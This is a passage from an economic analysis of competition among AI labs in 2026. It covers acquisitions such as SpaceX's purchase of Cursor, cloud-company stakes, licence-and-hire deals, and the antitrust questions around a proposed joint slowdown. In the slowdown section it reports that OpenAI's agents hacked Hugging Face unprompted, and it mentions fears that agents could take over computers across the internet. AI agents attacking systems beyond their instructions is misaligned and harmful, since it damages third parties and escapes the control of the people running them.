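A vertical merger can change the index later, if the application company starts buying from its new owner. Suppose a lab with 1% of the market buys a coding tool whose purchases make up 2.5 points of Anthropic's share and 1.5 points of OpenAI's, and then supplies all of this work itself. If the work counts as the lab's sales, the index falls from 4,068 to about 3,733. But a survey of API spending would probably miss the work, because one division of a company doesn't usually buy from another through a public API. The index would then fall only to about 4,024, even though the leaders would have lost the same revenue.

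### What economists have found about buying start-ups

The formula also gives zero when a company buys a start-up that has no sales yet, even if the start-up would have become a serious competitor. Economists have studied such purchases in other industries, and an invented example shows how their theories fit together.

Suppose an established firm earns 100 from its product, and a start-up has a competing project that would cost 20 to finish and then earn 50, for a profit of 30. If the start-up launched the product, the established firm's profit would fall to 60. If the established firm bought the start-up and finished the project, it would earn 115 from the two products together, because the new one would take many of its customers from the old one. Finishing the project would add 15 to the firm's earnings but cost 20, so the firm would rather shelve it. The firm would pay up to 40 to prevent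 the launch, and the start-up would accept anything above 30.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma call this a killer acquisition. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), they followed drug projects through development and found that a buyer was less likely to continue a project that overlapped with its own drugs, especially if the buyer faced little competition. They estimate that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were of this kind, and that a disproportionate number of these were just below the size that triggers antitrust scrutiny.

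Buying a company to shelve its project works less well in AI than in drugs. A patent lets a drug company stop others from making the same molecule, but engineers can leave a lab that closes their project and build something similar elsewhere. Labs are also short of good researchers, so they have reason to put a start-up's staff to work. It is more plausible that a merged company would drop one of two overlapping products. Cursor's Composer is a doubtful example of this. It had disappeared from the company's test results three months after the sale to SpaceX, which has its own Grok models, but newer general models had already overtaken it.

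Eric Rasmusen's *Entry for Buyout* (1988) models how the prospect of a sale attracts entrants that couldn't survive as competitors. Suppose the start-up in the example first has to spend 32 on research. It would lose 2 on its own but make 3 if it sold for 35, halfway between the lowest price it would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. Its founders therefore go ahead, but customers get no new product because the buyer shelves the project.

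SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor may well encourage people to found coding start-ups. Rasmusen's theory fits application companies better than frontier labs, which cost too much to build in the hope of a sale. The theory also concerns an established seller that pays to end competition, whereas SpaceX was trying to break into a market where it was weak.

Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales argue in *Kill Zone* (2020) that the prospect of a sale can also discourage entry. If customers expect a dominant platform to buy a start-up and add the start-up's features to its own product, they have less reason to switch early. The start-up then has fewer users, so the buyer can pay less for it. Suppose this hesitation cuts the project's earnings in the example from 50 to 40 and leaves the established firm with 65 after a launch. The project is then worth 20 to the start-up, and the buyer would pay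 at most 35. The halfway price of 27.5 doesn't cover the 32 spent on research, so nobody founds the company.

"Kill Zone" (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) reports that after large acquisitions by Google and Facebook, venture investment in start-ups similar to those acquired fell by over 40% within three years, compared with the rest of the software industry. That result is based on a small number of acquisitions. Prado and Bauer (2022) studied several hundred acquisitions by large technology companies and found a short-lived rise in venture funding.

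The kill-zone argument depends on network effects and high switching costs, which are weak for AI models, so acquisitions probably don't deter many new labs. Google's 2014 purchase of the London lab DeepMind even helped prompt entry. Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Elon Musk in 2015, partly so that someone other than Google would develop advanced AI first. The argument is stronger for applications. A company that relies on a coding tool risks losing access to some of the tool's models if the tool is sold, as Cursor's customers soon found.

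### How SpaceX came to own Cursor

When SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, xAI had built a frontier model but had few paying business customers. The investor blog ALTSS reports that Musk's stated reason for the merger was a plan for data centres in orbit, and that xAI had used up $2.5 billion of cash over six months while earning about $250 million. SpaceX had no models of its own, so the merger didn't reduce the number of model developers. xAI gained a richer parent company, and SpaceX got the Grok model, the Colossus training cluster and the live data feed of the social network X, according to Forrester's *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX's Grok And Cursor?*

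Grok still lacked users. According to Tunguz, its weekly volume had fallen 90% from its peak to 0.6 trillion tokens by April, and Anthropic was processing more than 100 times as much. Cursor had millions of users but depended on its competitors' models.

SpaceX announced in April that it had the right to buy Cursor or could pay $10 billion for the two companies to "work together", according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). The purchase price was $60 billion. Since SpaceX would owe $10 billion if it didn't buy, buying made financial sense if Cursor was worth more than $50 billion to it. Cursor would get a large payment either way, which made it less risky for Cursor to work closely with a single lab.

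On 16 June, days after going public, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that a SpaceX subsidiary would merge into Cursor, leaving Cursor wholly owned by SpaceX. Cursor's shareholders would receive $60 billion of SpaceX shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before completion. The $60 billion was about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue in May. Paying entirely in shares would let SpaceX keep its cash for data centres.

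SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor closed on 14 August, according to *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026). Cursor's staff joined SpaceX's AI business, then called SpaceXAI and since renamed SpaceXSI, to work on both Grok and Cursor. The two companies also began to merge their customer support teams (SpaceXSI, 2026).

### What each side gained, and what Cursor lost

Cursor gained compute, having complained in April that a shortage was holding its models back. Michael Truell, its chief executive, later announced that the model it was training with SpaceX would use 10 to 20 times as much compute as Cursor could get before. Asplund, in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, puts xAI's clusters at more than 700,000 GPUs, the chips that labs use to train and run models. Cursor promised its customers more capable models at lower prices when the deal closed.

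SpaceX gained customers and data by acquiring Cursor. The research firm IDC (2026) describes Cursor as a proven route into corporate software engineering, which SpaceX's AI division had failed to build by itself. Sunil reports that Morgan Stanley's analysts thought Cursor might bring SpaceX about $2.5 billion of revenue in 2026 and $13 billion in 2027. Even the 2027 figure is less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

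The data went into Grok 4.5, which the companies released in July. Musk described it as "roughly comparable" to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 but much faster, as quoted by Martin Peers of The Information. Anthropic had already released the stronger Fable 5, so by Musk's account Grok had moved closer to the leaders but had not caught up. Cursor also helped train Grok 4.6, which came out two days before the deal closed.

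The merger also offers Cursor a way out of the margin squeeze. In the earlier example, a programmer's monthly tokens cost $60 at API prices but only $36 for the lab to run, and the lab sold a $40 subscription. If Grok costs the same $36 to run, Cursor can now match that subscription and keep $4. This works only if most of the tokens come from Grok. If the programmer gets a fraction *x* of them from outside labs at API prices, the monthly cost is

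$$36(1-x) + 60x = 36 + 24x$$

The cost reaches $40 when *x* is one-sixth. Cursor would lose money on any programmer who used outside models for more than that, so it has a reason to steer customers towards Grok even if SpaceX never orders it to.

After SpaceX acquired Cursor, SpaceX's competitor OpenAI decided to stop supplying the merged company. Economists usually worry about the reverse, that a company formed by a vertical merger will refuse to supply its competitors. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published two weeks after the acquisition was completed, announced that OpenAI was ending Cursor's contract, which it could cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed to shut off access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and refused to provide any future models in the meantime, including Astra, which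 it launched in September.

OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It alleged that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also had a commercial motive to stop supplying Cursor, because it sells Codex, a direct competitor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that Cursor already had Grok 4.5 to offer in place of OpenAI's models.

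Before OpenAI's decision, Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, when news broke that OpenAI was in talks to buy it, according to Kilo's *Congratulations Cursor on being acquired by SpaceX!*. Kilo has a commercial interest here, because it sells a competitor to Cursor and advertises that it can use any model. Still, two cut-offs in similar circumstances suggest that a coding tool can't count on keeping its model suppliers once a lab that competes with them owns it.

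### Are SpaceXAI's new customers really Cursor's?

Kharazian reports that 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid SpaceXAI in October, up 2.2 percentage points from September. That is about 1,900 more customers in a sample of more than 85,000 businesses. Kharazian now expects a three-way race that will put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. But if Ramp had started to count Cursor's existing customers as SpaceXAI's, the rise would not measure demand for Grok.

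The timing suggests that Ramp didn't reclassify them all when the deal closed. Ramp puts xAI's adoption at 3.5% in August and 4.1% in September, so there was no large jump in the first full month after completion. Adoption had also been growing before the deal, from the 1.5% that Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025) reported for July 2025.

Ramp also lists xAI and Cursor separately in its token spending figures, and a Ramp page on coding tools still listed Cursor as its own vendor in September. Ramp's (2026) ranking of fast-growing software companies describes SpaceXSI as the developer of Grok and doesn't mention Cursor. Kharazian credits the growth to Grok's coding product and to Grok Bot, an agent for office work.

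It is unknown how much of the 2.2-point rise in October came from Cursor. Ramp identifies AI purchases from the merchant's name and the items on each bill, but it doesn't explain how it treats payments to Cursor. If SpaceX began billing some Cursor customers that month, Ramp could have counted them. Most of the 6.3% are probably Grok customers.

xAI looks less impressive by spending than by customer numbers. Among businesses that use Ramp's token-tracking product, its share of token spending was 2.2% in the week ending 23 October, down from 2.5% four weeks earlier. Cursor's was 0.1%, so combining the two would raise the HHI by less than half a point. The HHI for this group rose from about 4,590 to 4,900 over the same four weeks because Anthropic won back nine percentage points from OpenAI. These businesses aren't a representative sample, and token spending may miss customers who pay for Grok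 by subscription. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that SpaceXAI's new customers have made the market less concentrated.

### What would have happened without the sale?

Cursor and SpaceX could have kept working together as separate companies. SpaceX would have owed $10 billion, and Cursor could still have used its data centres. Both companies would probably have gained from a better Grok, and Cursor would have had a much better chance of keeping access to OpenAI's models. This looks better for competition than the purchase. However, Cursor might not have shared its most valuable data with a lab that could end the partnership. The release of Grok 4.5 before the purchase was completed doesn't settle whether it would have, because the companies had already signed the sale agreement.

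Without a deal, Cursor could have kept adapting open-weight models and making the labs compete for its business. But it was losing share to Claude Code and Codex, and general models were overtaking its own. It might also have sold to a different buyer. CNBC reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had approached Cursor's parent company about a purchase before turning to Windsurf. A sale to OpenAI would have given a market leader Cursor's customers and data.

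SpaceXAI would probably have been weaker without Cursor. Grok had lost most of its token volume, and SpaceX was earning money by renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. It might have settled for that business and stopped competing with them. But if Grok succeeded, SpaceX would need more of its capacity for its own models and might rent less to competitors.

The purchase therefore looks good for competition if SpaceXAI takes substantial business from Anthropic and OpenAI. If SpaceXAI's share of API spending rose from near zero to 10%, and it took that share evenly, the HHI would fall to about 3,400, just as it would after a new lab's entry. If its share stays near 2%, the purchase will mainly have turned a large neutral buyer into a supplier's sales channel.

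### What the leading labs buy

The leaders have mostly bought companies that make tools rather than competing models. OpenAI bought Ona in June 2026 to give its Codex agents secure workspaces where they can work for long periods, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *OpenAI Acquire Ona to Expand Codex Platform* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which tests changes to software products, and Anthropic bought Bun, which Claude Code runs on. Meta bought PlayAI, a voice start-up, the same year, but reached the frontier by building Muse Wonder itself.

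None of these purchases directly raises the HHI for models, but they can still strengthen the leaders in coding, where Claude Code and Codex already receive most of the spending. The effect on competitors depends on whether they can still use the acquired tools. If OpenAI reserved Ona's workspaces for Codex, for example, a smaller coding company would have to build or find an alternative. Improvements that OpenAI makes only for Codex would not reduce competitors' access to the tools.

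Google's purchase of DeepMind had a larger effect on who makes models. DeepMind had almost no sales in 2014, so the calculated increase in HHI would have been zero. It later merged with Google's other AI research group and now develops Gemini. An independent DeepMind might have become another large seller of models, but it might also have run out of money, since Google paid its losses for years. The purchase created a strong competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also removed a possible competitor to Google.

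### When a purchase strengthens a challenger

An acquisition strengthens a challenger when a small provider gains something it could not easily have built and uses it to win customers from the leaders. If a leader buys a company that sells competing models, or probably would have sold them, the acquisition removes a challenger.

A merger between two small firms raises the concentration index much less than a large firm's purchase of a small one. Sellers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 5% of API spending. If two of them with shares of 3% and 2% merged, the index would rise by 12 points, and the merged firm could cancel that rise by taking about an eighth of a percentage point from Anthropic. If Anthropic bought the firm with 3%, the index would rise by 330 points, and any further share Anthropic won would raise it more.

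Small developers that merge don't necessarily keep competing. Databricks bought MosaicML, a developer of open-weight models, for $1.3 billion in 2023. The combined company released its own general-purpose model, DBRX, in March 2024. A year later it signed a deal to sell Anthropic's models to its customers, and then signed a similar one with OpenAI.

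## Can partial deals and cooperation between labs reduce competition?

A company can lose much of its independence without being acquired. Cloud companies own parts of OpenAI and Anthropic and supply their computing power, and large technology companies have hired the leaders of smaller companies and licensed those companies' technology. These deals have strengthened some challengers and weakened others. Competition could also suffer if independent labs agreed to slow down together, as several of their leaders proposed in September 2026.

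### Cloud companies as investors, suppliers and competitors

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic since 2023. By January 2025 the three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC. The FTC also points out that all three cloud companies develop their own models. Each therefore competes with a lab that it invests in and supplies.

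Much of the money that a cloud company invests in a lab comes back to it, because the lab spends heavily on its cloud services, as OpenAI does on Microsoft's. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on computing that costs the cloud company $2.4 billion to provide. The cloud company has in effect paid $2.4 billion for shares that would cost an ordinary investor $4 billion. It can afford to outbid other investors, and it gains a large customer that may find it hard to leave.

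In a January 2025 report on the partnership contracts, FTC staff found that the cloud companies had acquired large stakes in the labs, some rights to share their revenue, and some say over their decisions and choice of suppliers. The staff worried mainly that other developers might find it harder to get computing and engineers, and that the labs might become locked in to one cloud (summarised in MLex, *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study*, 2025, and the FTC's announcement). The cloud companies also get technical and business information that may be unavailable to others. For example, a lab that orders chips months ahead gives its supplier a good idea of when it will train its next model.

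The staff described these as possible effects and didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported part of the report and dissented from the rest. He now chairs the FTC.

A stake can also weaken competition without giving the investor any control. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents that the New York Times obtained, and had no voting rights. If Google took a customer from Anthropic and Anthropic lost $100 of profit, $14 of that loss would fall on Google as a shareholder. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop (2000) adjusted the HHI for this effect. If one firm owns a fraction *β* of a competitor but doesn't control it, the adjusted index rises by

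$$\Delta = \beta \times s_1 \times s_2$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two firms' percentage shares. On Menlo's 2026 figures for API spending, a 14% stake would add about 69 points (0.14 × 9 × 55), while a full merger of Google and Anthropic would add 990. The stake alone would stay under the 100-point limit in the American merger guidelines. Google's current stake may be different, and the formula assumes that Google's managers take the value of its shares into account when they compete.

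The case for these partnerships is that they paid for competition that might not otherwise exist. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a profitable parent company to buy its computing power. Microsoft's money helped OpenAI challenge Google, and money from Amazon and Google helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI. The investors don't seem to have protected their own models from this competition, since Google's share of API spending fell sharply in the year Anthropic's rose.

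Having several investors also limits each one's power over a lab. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon and Google, and in November 2025 it added Microsoft. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to $30 billion of purchases. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for longer. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, but it kept a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI promised to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

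### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff, but the start-up remains a separate company. Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data for labs, was similar, but Meta bought a minority stake instead of a licence.

| Deal | Reported price | What the larger company got | What stayed separate |
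|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Licence, two founders and most of the staff | A smaller company selling AI to businesses |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49% stake without votes, and the chief executive | The training-data business |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Licence, the chief executive and some researchers | The coding tool and its customers |
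| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Licence, the founder and other senior staff | Groq's cloud service |

Inflection was a weak independent lab, but it had built its own chatbot and a model that it claimed came close to GPT-4. After its deal with Microsoft, it stopped competing at the frontier. Its former staff began building models for Microsoft, which could make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI.

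Google hired experienced people from Windsurf to work on its own coding agent. Within days, Cognition bought the rest of the company, including its customers and revenue, and became a larger independent competitor. This outcome may well have been better for competition than OpenAI's earlier plan to buy all of Windsurf.

Once Meta owned half of Scale AI, rival labs had a reason to stop using it, because a lab's orders for training data can reveal what it wants its next model to do. Scale's customers included Google and OpenAI, and Google reportedly planned to leave after the deal. Meta put Scale's founder in charge of its new AI group and later reached the frontier with Muse Wonder. The deal may therefore have weakened a neutral supplier while strengthening a challenger, although Meta spent far more on computing and on other researchers.

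Nvidia's deal with Groq is the most worrying of the four, because Nvidia already dominated AI chips and Groq designed chips for running models. The reported price was almost three times Groq's $6.9 billion valuation from three months earlier. Nvidia may have paid that much because the technology was valuable to it or because Groq might have become a serious competitor, but the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

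### Why merger rules can miss these deals

American law requires companies to report a purchase in advance only if it involves voting shares or assets worth more than a threshold, currently $133.9 million. All four deals cost more than that. But employees aren't assets under this rule, a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't count as a purchase, and Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. The FTC can still investigate a deal that nobody had to report, but by then the staff may already have moved.

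Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal if the buyer gains at least "material influence" over another business and that business passes a test of British sales or market share. The European Commission normally uses a sales test too. Young AI companies often sell too little to meet such tests, even if they have excellent researchers.

The table gives the main decisions on these deals.

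| Deal | Authority and date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, 2024 | Not a reviewable merger |
| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA, September 2024 | A merger, but no likely harm |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | Closed without a decision |
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Outside its powers |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | Outside its powers |
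| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | Outside its powers |

The CMA's decision on Inflection matters most for future deals, because the CMA treated a team and its know-how as a business that Microsoft had acquired. It cleared the deal because Inflection wasn't a strong competitor. The European Commission also thought the deal was a merger, but Inflection's European sales were too small to trigger an EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to review it anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries couldn't refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

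The Microsoft–OpenAI case took longest. The CMA asked for comments in December 2023, formally opened its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The law firm Macfarlanes explains that the CMA spent most of those 15 months establishing whether it had the power to act, and that the partnership changed in the meantime.

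The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but didn't fully control it. Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, so the CMA could have opened a new review only if that influence had since increased to control. A CMA director warned that the decision was not "a clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The decision therefore concerns the CMA's legal powers and provides little evidence about whether the partnership harms competition.

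Enforcement in this area is still developing. Ferguson told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the FTC would look at whether companies use hiring deals to avoid merger review, but this was a statement of intent, not a finding against any company. The OECD recommends closer scrutiny of partnerships and acquisitions that could lock in users or shut out competitors. It warns that preferential partnerships with the leading chip and cloud companies could give a few firms a permanent advantage.

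### The call to slow down together

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed that the labs improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. Second, OpenAI disclosed in July that more than 1,000 of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, without being instructed to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

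Under Amodei's plan, labs would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not propose to halt training.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business responded favourably the same day. The idea already had support inside the labs. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees had signed a statement in July asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary.

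A lab can slow down on its own. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a lab that slows down for long risks losing customers to those that don't. Amodei proposes that the labs coordinate, which he says would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

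### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm, but they generally treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court might treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

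The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. If each lab decides for itself when to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. A contract that commits them all to stop is much riskier. Felstead also considers a design in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers a pause when one proves dangerous. He thinks labs could defend this design more easily, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. The commitments and checks that would make a pause effective would also help to prove that the labs had an agreement.

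Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead points out that a law requiring labs to stop at certain capability levels would largely solve the problem, because the labs would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the labs didn't need to wait for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, pointed out that airlines already share sensitive information for safety. The airline example is a good precedent for sharing test results, but a weaker one for agreeing to build models more slowly.

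Congress had considered antitrust protection for safety cooperation before Amodei's essay. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that included it, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

### The lawsuit and the government's response

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the leaders' public statements on 12 September formed an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accept each lab's right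 to slow down alone and don't object to the labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

These are allegations. The subscribers would have to show that public support for a proposal amounted to an agreement, and it may be hard to show that anyone has slowed down. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index kept rising quickly in the autumn, although work on the newest models probably began before September.

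The Trump administration was hostile to an antitrust exemption. Ferguson said the labs were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of a request for both regulation and an exemption at once. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (moat-digging means using the rules to keep competitors out) describes the requested exemption as broad, but Amodei had called for a narrow one.

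Some outside critics agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". He competes with the labs he criticises, but a cartel would also be most likely to hurt smaller developers.

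Whether regulation keeps out newcomers depends partly on which companies it covers. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that OpenAI backs a bill called the FRONTIER Act, which would impose outside audits only on the top labs. A small entrant wouldn't have to pay for these audits until it became successful. If every developer instead had to spend $50 million a year on compliance, the rule would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of its revenue at the third quarter's rate, but it would cost a company with $1 billion of revenue 5%.

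The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the inquiry concerns risks to consumers and possible violations of the FTC Act. The joint slowdown is not its stated subject, and the inquiry began in the summer, before Amodei's essay. The Act covers competition as well as consumer protection, so the FTC could widen the inquiry, but it has not accused the labs of forming a cartel. The day before the FTC confirmed the inquiry, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

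### Who would gain from a slowdown?

The effect on concentration depends on which developers slow down and on the kind of limit. Suppose followers are three months of progress behind the leaders and a limit lasts six months. In the table, a month of progress means what a lab achieves in a month at full speed.

| Limit | Leaders' progress | Followers' progress | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
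| Half speed for the leaders only | 3 months | 6 months | none |
| Half speed for everyone | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Nobody may pass the leaders' current level | none | 3 months | none |

A limit that applies only to the leaders lets followers catch up. If everyone works at half speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but followers need six months instead of three to reach the leaders' current level, so the leaders have twice as long to charge for work that no cheaper model can do. A fixed ceiling on capability helps followers even if it applies to everyone. These examples probably overstate how much followers would gain, because followers learn from the leaders' research and models and would slow down somewhat if the leaders did.

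A joint slowdown could also save the leaders money. If Anthropic spends about $24 billion a year on research compute, as the rough estimate based on its filing suggests, cutting this by a quarter would save $6 billion. If it made the cut alone, it could lose customers, but if its main competitors did the same, it might keep its customers as well as the savings. This is why such agreements raise suspicion under antitrust law even when the companies have a sincere reason for them.

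Amodei's second step would cover labs in democratic countries, but most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. If only the American labs slowed down, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek could close the gap, which would increase competition and put more pressure on prices. But Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors catch up" and make everyone less safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore calls for pursuing safety cooperation with China while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. The more effective those controls are, the more a slowdown would protect the American leaders from competition.
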